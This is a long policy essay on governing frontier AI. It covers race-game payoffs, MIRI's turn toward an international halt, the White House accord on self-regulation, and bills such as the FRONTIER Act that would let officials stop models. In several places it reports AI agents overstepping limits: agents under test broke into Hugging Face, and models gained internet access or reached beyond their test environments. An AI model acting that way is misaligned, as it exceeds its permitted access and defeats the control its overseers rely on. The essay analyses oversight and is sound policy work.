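If its rival goes slowly, a country's payoff is 73.6 for going fast and 57 for going slowly. If its rival goes fast, the payoffs are 39 and 22.4. Each country therefore goes fast whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 39 when they could have had 57. They do this even though both governments understand the situation and know that the chance of disaster rises sevenfold if both hurry.

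Salamon's remark that nobody profits if AI kills everyone was a reply to Ken Taylor, a Stanford philosopher who expected people to make a mess of superhuman AI because they make a mess of everything. She contrasted AI with the atomic bomb: if Germany had got the bomb first and taken over the world, somebody would have profited. The numbers above leave out most of her point. They put losing 80 points below winning but disaster only 20 points below losing, so a government with those values would care four times as much about the difference between winning and losing as about the difference between losing and disaster.

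To correct this, let a disaster cost each country an amount D, so that it is worth −D instead of 0. Whatever the rival does, going fast still brings a country 16.6 points before that cost, and it adds 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Going slowly is the better choice when

0.15 × D > 16.6, which means D > 111, approximately.

Above that threshold, each country does best by going slowly, even without an agreement with the other. Most people would surely rate human extinction as bad enough to pass it, so Salamon's argument is strong if leaders believe the risks, but they may not. If each government thought that its own haste added only 5 percentage points to the risk, the threshold would rise to about 516. Doubts about the evidence can therefore make racing look sensible as well as delay government action.

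Investors may be harder to deter than governments. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Muehlhauser asked why anyone would fund a project with a decent chance of destroying everything. Miller answered that selfish investors ignore the total risk and consider only how much their own money adds to it. If someone else would fund the project anyway, their money adds almost nothing. They would suffer any disaster whether or not they invested, so they may as well share in the profits. A great power can't use this excuse as easily, because its own choice in the game changes the risk by 15 percentage points.

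### Whether the winner takes everything

The economist Robin Hanson called the assumptions in Miller's (2012) chapter *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity* "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". The chapter imagines one public company that builds the whole system and succeeds so quickly that nobody else can react. When Muehlhauser asked him to clarify, Hanson said he would assume an entire AI industry, in which each firm makes a small part of the product and each innovation improves that part only slightly. *Elites and AI* quotes Hanson's criticism right after Miller's passages on races between countries and companies, but those passages are not from the chapter Hanson was criticizing.

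In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Hanson doubted that one AI could make itself more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks. He quoted Miller's summary of his view, which compares the idea to a James Bond villain whose few henchmen out-invent every weapons developer on Earth. On this view, an AI slightly smarter than the best human scientist would have no chance of gaining such a lead over everyone else combined.

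The objection matters for states as well, because racing is tempting only if the winner gains far more than the loser. Suppose leading in AI is more like leading in any other industry, so winning is worth 70 and losing 50. The average is still 60, so each country gets 57 if both go slowly and 39 if both go fast, as before. But a country that goes fast alone now gets 54.4, and its slow rival gets 41.6. Going slowly is therefore better whatever the rival does, even if disaster is again worth 0. With the same average and risks, racing is the better choice only when winning is worth at least 28 points more than losing.

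Miller conceded much of this. In the interview, he said that his chapter's analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, is unlikely enough. He agreed that one would break sharply with the history of technology, but still thought there was a significant chance of it. The frontier companies of 2026 are closer to Hanson's picture in that several compete and none has a long lead. But each builds a complete model, and those models already write much of the code for their successors, so Miller's scenario is easier to take seriously than it was in 2012.

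Pessimists about US-China rivalry may also underrate the chance of agreement. A MIRI memo, updated on 13 October 2026, collects statements from the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, and argues that China has signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Such statements are weak evidence of what China would do, since a country that planned to race would also want its rival to expect restraint. But they give American leaders a reason to test that willingness before assuming that a race is inevitable.

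### What pessimists want to do about it

People who expect governments to fail have reached very different conclusions. In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted a small group to solve the technical problem of making AI friendly. That October he discussed MIRI's strategy with Muehlhauser, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Amodei, who had not yet founded Anthropic. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He had little hope that giving safety results to a careless project at the last moment would work, because he thought its developers would have to design for safety from the start.

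Steinhardt pointed out that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in a system's development they can add safety measures. Building safety in from the beginning takes the least technical work but the most outreach, because other developers have to be persuaded early. So unless the small group builds the AI itself, it still depends on the judgment of outsiders.

Others want to slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but they believe a delay could leave the world ready for it. A delay would address the complaint about timing by giving slow legislatures a better chance to catch up. It would help less with broken institutions, which could waste the extra years.

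MIRI wants an international ban that lasts as long as necessary. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without risks such as human extinction. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, the ban should be international because catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods. An enforced ban would change the incentives to race, because a country that went fast would no longer expect to keep what it gained. But the ban requires more cooperation from governments than any other proposal here, and MIRI itself long expected very little of them.

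### How MIRI came to ask for a halt

MIRI has changed its mind before. Its chief executive, Bourgon (2024), writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who cared about the risks of AI. It moved to mathematical research in 2013 and added work that relied more on engineering in 2017. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed".

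MIRI turned to governments in 2023, and Bourgon gives two causes. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, especially after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proved more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

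The new strategy put policy and communications ahead of research. By May 2024, MIRI aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). If governments would not agree to that yet, Bourgon wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

This is less inconsistent with the institute's opinion of governments than it looks, because its judgment was comparative. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan seemed even less likely to. Suppose MIRI had given technical research a 5% chance of success and policy 1%, then lowered the first to 1% and raised the second to 2%. It would have become more pessimistic overall and still had good reason to switch. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) similarly describes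 the institute as more pessimistic about solving alignment and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments.

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued for a "law of continued failure", under which a system that is failing badly will not start acting competently after one more prod. That is harder to reconcile with what happened six years later, when MIRI changed course largely because officials had responded to ChatGPT more sensibly than it had predicted. Either the law was too strong or officials had only begun to talk sensibly, which is much easier than halting an industry. Nearly three years after Bourgon's announcement, no major power has ordered a halt.

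A colleague of Bourgon's at MIRI disagreed with the change, and Bourgon printed the dissent with the announcement. The colleague argued that research was still the institute's greater advantage, and expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. An outside commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical work.

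Halting AI would demand less judgment from officials than managing it, because they would only have to prevent anyone from building a system, not decide whether it was safe. They would need that judgment to end the halt, however, and Bourgon doubted that regulators could easily tell when it was safe to proceed. Soares suggested that researchers work on enhancing human intelligence or copying human brains into computers instead of trying to build AGI from scratch. Bourgon thought that this route was far less risky and that officials could more easily recognise its success.

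## The case for leaving safety to the companies

If officials would struggle to judge when AI is safe, they could leave that judgment to the people who build it. Engineers at a frontier company watch a model throughout its training and know which tests it failed. They can stop a training run in an afternoon, far faster than Congress could act. If the model does harm, the company can lose customers and be taken to court under existing laws on fraud, hacking and negligence. A special law for frontier AI might add little, and if it came too early, it could require the wrong precautions and slow American companies in their race with China.

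The argument assumes that a company will notice trouble before outsiders do, and that harm to the public will cost the company enough to make it careful. It does not require executives to be good people. The first assumption is usually true, but the second is much less certain.

### Who makes the argument

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, bases his case mainly on incentives. Three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, he wrote that every lab already has a reason to train its models safely and the power to do so alone (Associated Press, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). He argued that people will not want agents that ignore what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). As proof, he said that Meta had held back its agent Muse for several months to make it more secure, and had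 committed most of its computing power to serving users instead of pursuing AI that improves itself. Meta also uses independent evaluators in several areas, and he said that "other labs can just do this too" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*).

Jensen Huang makes the case more bluntly. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips on which many AI companies train their models, so his business does well when they hurry. In Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, he says that market forces are enough and no new laws are needed. He says companies should go as fast as they can, hold back any product they are not confident in, and pause to fix anything that seems to be getting out of control. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) reports that he later went further, saying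 that a lab that can't control its systems should close. That would be a very strict rule if somebody enforced it, but under self-regulation the lab itself decides whether it has lost control.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, calls safety the industry's responsibility and worries most that regulation by Congress could "smother American innovation", as TheWrap reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Two days later he said that companies could slow down without a government order, according to WBOI's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He expected them to behave well because they want to reassure investors, consumers and the public, as he explained in Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026).

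In Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*, Johnson asks for a single national framework that would protect children and spare companies a patchwork of state rules. But on the day of the White House accord he promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Much of what he said that month argued against a moratorium, which he thought would give China the lead. Someone could accept everything he says about China and still want inspectors, so this is not an objection to Amodei's milder request.

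President Trump relies on ordinary law enforcement as well as on the companies. According to Rugaber and colleagues, he told reporters that the Justice Department and the FBI already amount to regulation. He also describes the contest with China as one with no second place.

### How much of the loss a company bears

Zuckerberg's point about customers holds for faults that customers can see and dislike. Someone whose agent books the wrong flight will try another company's. But an agent that helps its user break into a stranger's network has done what the user asked, so the user has no reason to switch, and the stranger is not a customer. Hugging Face, for example, could not have protected itself in July by switching to a different chatbot.

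The stranger can sue, however, and Zuckerberg counts "significant" liability as another reason for companies to take care. Thomas noted that, weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. Lawsuits can hurt even a very large company, but by the time Meta settled, children had been using the products for years.

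A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Suppose that hurrying a model added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. These figures for the disaster are invented. The expected cost to everyone would be

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

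but the most that a company of OpenAI's size could expect to lose is

0.01 × $1.4 trillion = $14 billion.

If hurrying were worth $30 billion to the company, it could expect to profit from taking the risk, even though the expected damage would be more than three times its gain. For a disaster that did less than $1.4 trillion of damage, the company's expected cost would equal the expected damage, provided that courts traced the harm to the company and made it pay in full. Liability therefore protects less well against the largest harms than against smaller ones.

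It is also unclear how existing law applies to AI. By late October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, had opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force was to consider whether and how liability law could hold such companies accountable. Its report is due around the start of February 2027. AI companies are subject to the law, but they cannot yet predict how much they would owe if one of their agents went rogue.

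### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the White House put the case for self-regulation into a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order Trump signed the same day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The signers open by making each company responsible for its own technology. They say this responsibility starts with internal processes, which a company that trains and deploys frontier models needs to keep the technology behaving as intended and to catch any problems promptly. NDTV Profit (2026) lists those who signed with Trump as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk and Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos also came to the White House that day but are not among the signatories.

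The companies promised four layers of control. On 3 December, they and the US administration set dates for each layer, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
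| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from staff and auditors and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

If an agent under test finds a way onto the open internet, the company's controls should catch it. If they don't, the internal team should find out why, and an auditor might notice if the team keeps overlooking such failures. The board committee hears from both the team and the auditor and can insist on a repair. This arrangement is sensible, and the auditor is probably its most valuable part, because companies have so far done much of the safety testing of their own models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord*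 points out. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Musk called the accord "grading each other's homework" and thought this better than having companies assess only themselves.

But the accord has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. If every auditor uses a different test, nobody can compare one company's pass with another's.

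Trump called the accord "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution, while Johnson called it a statement of principles. Johnson's description is more accurate, since ignoring the accord would not in itself break any law. The closest thing to a penalty is FTC action against deceptive business practices, which might include breaking a public promise about safety.

None of the deadlines had arrived when the signers met in December, nine weeks after the ceremony, so there is no record of compliance yet. The timetable is a little odd, because companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for those auditors to check. Sacks saw the accord as companies "accepting responsibility", Basu reported, but Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The signers acknowledged that it might make sense to write the steps into law as the technology evolves,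 according to The Western Journal.

### What companies have done without an order

There is better evidence of how companies behave when they find a problem. In August 2026 OpenAI took a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's safety standards in internal tests. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks.

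No regulator ordered these decisions, and none could easily have done so in time, since the problems came to light inside the companies. Altman described the policy on television on the day of the accord, saying that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". These decisions support the view that companies can restrain themselves.

They are weaker evidence that companies will do so reliably. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and its executives had reportedly dismissed internal warnings months before. Restraint also depends on a company seeing what its models are doing, and its staff may know more about a model than anyone else and still not know enough. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own AI agents.

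The public also mostly hears about cases where a company paused. If staff raise a concern and managers go ahead anyway, outsiders may never learn of it unless someone leaks it. A list of pauses therefore cannot show how often companies pause when they should.

A company that stops alone also suffers, though perhaps less than it seems. Amodei said in September, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, that businesses were using maybe 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could offer. A company that stopped improving its models would therefore still have plenty to sell, but it would lose its position to rivals. With rivals so close behind, a company can spend weeks on a safety problem but probably not a year, even if the problem needs a year. The known pauses in training have been short, lasting from eleven days to about six weeks.

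### What became of the earlier promises

Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had already made voluntary safety commitments to a president. Joe Biden obtained such commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, and Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024. The commitments included having independent experts test models before release, so for those five companies, the accord's promise to bring in outsiders was partly a repeat.

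The Biden administration offered the pledges as a step toward law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action" and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed an executive order within weeks. By the following July, federal agencies had reported finishing every task due under it on time, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Congress passed no law on frontier safety. Three years after the first pledges, the federal government was again relying on promises from many of the same companies.

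It is harder to say how well the companies kept their word, because the pledges carried no penalties and gave no agency the right to inspect, so most of the evidence is what companies chose to publish. The incidents of 2026 suggest that a promise to test was not enough, though they do not prove that anyone broke a promise, since a company can test a model carefully and still miss something. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all signed in 2023, and all three have disclosed cases in which models under test reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

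### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If a company would lose its position by stopping alone, all the companies could agree to stop together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. A company may generally decide on its own to delay a product, but competitors may not agree to hold back, because such agreements usually leave customers with worse products or higher prices. The biologists who put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s had less to fear from antitrust law because they were not rival businesses selling to the public.

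In September Amodei asked the government for permission to coordinate. Days later Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, though he did not name Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable, because an outsider would find it hard to tell whether companies that agreed to slow down were preventing a disaster or saving money on training and protecting their lead over smaller firms.

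On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that their executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers will probably have to show more than that, because executives can voice the same opinion without having agreed to anything, and rivals may lawfully do the same thing for separate reasons. But even a weak suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage talks with competitors about the pace of development.

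The problem remains under the accord. Its signers promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published answers from antitrust experts on how the law should treat cooperation on AI safety. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

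Companies could learn from guidance which kinds of cooperation are legally safe. Sharing the details of a break-in, or a method for testing models, takes nothing away from customers and may well be legal already. But customers do lose something when companies agree to delay the next model, and guidance alone might not protect such an agreement. Companies may therefore find it easiest to cooperate on everything except pace, which is what Amodei most wants them to coordinate. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid this problem, because each would be obeying the law instead of making a bargain with its rivals.

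## The case for binding law, national or international

Unlike a voluntary promise, a law binds a company that would rather not comply. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. It is therefore not enough for most companies to keep their promises. Suppose each of five frontier companies has a 90% chance of keeping its safety promises for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

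The case for law also rests on who may take risks with other people's lives. Shareholders in an AI company have agreed to the risks it takes with their money, but a patient whose medical records are stolen by an AI agent has not agreed to any risk. A legislature can accept risks on that patient's behalf, however clumsily, because voters can remove its members. Altman came close to conceding this when he wrote, in a post printed in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

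Even if every company kept its promises, and no law were needed to catch careless ones, companies would still be choosing how much danger everyone else must live with. Governments have the right to make that choice, but they may make it badly, so much depends on how a law is written.

### Who could stop a model, and on what showing

In June 2026, Amodei proposed treating frontier models like airliners, which must pass technical inspection before they carry passengers. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or private firms under government supervision would run the tests. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

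A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so a check before release would have come too late. Amodei's five principles of 30 November, as summarized in Hot Air's hostile commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), would regulate more of what happens inside a company. Developers would have to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the model, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Outside evaluators would work within each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.

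The remaining two principles concern speed. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help develop later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. People could use that time to look for faults before the model passed them on. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei would also have an agency set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. The agency could stop any model that crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent.

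The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that took in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

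The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons beyond what is publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. Weighing the two requires judgments about values as well as engineering, and the bill leaves much of this to a private verifier. People who want law so that elected bodies decide how much risk is acceptable have reason to be uneasy about this.

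A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to rule. At the hearing, the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
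3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. The final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes new findings. A federal court can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

No court can review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. The secretary could therefore stop a company for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the facts justified the order.

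The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be some way off. A company would surely argue for a stricter reading, in which the catastrophe itself must be close, as the word "imminent" suggests. If evaluators thought a model had a 10% chance of escaping control within a year, the literal reading might let the secretary act and the stricter one might not.

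The July break-in probably would not have justified an order by itself, because the damage was far below $1 billion. The secretary would have had to show that the same model could cause much more damage. But the bill also makes developers report any loss of control, and lets officials order a new assessment after such an incident. OpenAI would probably have had to explain the incident to the government even if it could have kept working.

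Anthropic was meanwhile circulating a weaker draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei asked for licensed testers, a power to block models before danger was imminent, and freedom for states to go further. The text Anthropic's lobbyists give Congress may matter more than this public essay.

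Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That could work on a model running on the company's own computers, but it would do little about copies that strangers had already downloaded. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions.

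A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, creating a Department of AI and permanently banning superintelligence. The ban would settle in advance whether the risk is worth taking, but officials would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent. AI already beats nearly everyone at some tasks, so a careless definition could outlaw useful tools or miss dangerous systems.

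| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Government, after outside tests | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Release |
| Amodei, November | A qualified agency | Capability above a threshold without the required safeguards | Training, internal use, release |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use, release |
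| Anthropic's draft bill | Government, through a court | Imminent catastrophic risk | A model the court agrees to block |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | One of certain emergencies | A model already running |
| Senate draft | Federal government | That the model is unsafe | Release |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, by banning it in advance | That the system is superintelligent | Superintelligence, permanently |

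The proposals mainly differ over what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Amodei's November plan makes a developer whose model crosses a threshold wait until the required safeguards are in place, while the FRONTIER Act lets the developer continue until someone finds a danger. Researchers still cannot reliably predict what a frontier model will do, so the safety of many models could be uncertain. Whether developers must wait or can continue by default in those cases may therefore matter more than which agency is in charge.

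### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

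Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A rule might require a developer to show that people can still monitor a model once its perplexity on a fixed set of texts falls below a set threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

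Testing how well a model predicts text has an advantage over counting the arithmetic operations used to train it, because the test measures the model directly. But predicting text well is not the same as being dangerous, and a single score cannot show how far a system exceeds people. Regulators would also have to keep the test texts secret, since a company could otherwise train its model on them.

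OpenAI's essay calls these shared standards, and the company has a commercial reason to want them shared. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Shared standards would let cautious companies avoid that disadvantage, according to a passage quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. But without legal force, they would have the same weakness as the White House accord. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, was more direct, telling Axios there is "no path forward without regulation", VandeHei and Allen reported.

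### Whether the industry would write the rules for itself

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since at least October 2025. In August 2026 he attacked Demis Hassabis's proposal for an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects waits for approval to delay models while China pulls ahead, and the costs to fall hardest on start-ups.

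The FRONTIER Act partly answers the complaint about start-ups, because those below its size threshold would not need a verifier and might even gain an advantage. Sacks is right that a fixed cost weighs more on smaller firms. If a verifier cost $50 million a year, an invented figure, a company just large enough to need one, with average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, would pay 3% of its revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion would pay 0.1%.

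Exempting small developers creates a different problem, because they can release dangerous models too. Safety advocates worry especially about models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Legislators have to either exempt some risky firms or burden some harmless ones.

Computing thresholds are hard to set. Hot Air objects that Anthropic's sample bill would cover firms far from the frontier, because it applies to models trained with 10²⁵ operations and today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, so the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ could miss the models it is meant to cover. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

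Some people on the left want strict laws but distrust the companies asking for them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The motive is hard to infer from the proposal, because a limit on development can benefit the leader but can also let rivals below the threshold keep catching up.

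A bill's clauses help show whether industry has captured it. A law that binds only the largest firms looks less like capture than one that lets them off lightly, but both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would limit state law, which companies might want. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the Act's targets. A safety group complained that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

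Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both statements and agrees with them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Anthropic's lobbyists support a bill with those terms, the charge of regulatory capture will be harder to sustain.

### Who checks the checkers

Few people outside the industry know enough to evaluate a frontier model. Hot Air concludes that Anthropic and its associates funded or built most of the organisations that could do the work, so evaluators would be independent only in law. The article goes too far in treating shared funding as proof of control. But the field is small and its people have worked together for years, so a regulator should expect conflicts of interest.

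The FRONTIER Act requires licensed verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and officials must revoke the licence of any verifier that loses its independence. Congress's auditors would report on the verifiers' independence every year. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competition between licensed verifiers would keep their methods more up to date than a fixed test in a statute.

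Competition for clients could also make verifiers lenient. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Policy Gradients' defence of the bill, notes that each developer may hire the licensed verifier of its choice. A verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the developer, and the bill protects it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it committed wilful misconduct. The threat of losing its licence therefore has to be the main deterrent. Congress could weaken the incentive to be lenient by having the Commerce Department assign a verifier to each company.

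Evaluators also need to see what companies are doing. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that a law can define a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers inspect at any time, and companies would at least find that harder to satisfy with paperwork.

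### Whether officials would abuse the power

Amodei's June essay asks for safeguards against political favouritism in decisions to block models, and has a separate section on preventing governments from using AI to entrench themselves. So it is unfair of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, to complain that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. But even with safeguards on paper, an official with power over a trillion-dollar company could use that power to reward friends or extract favours.

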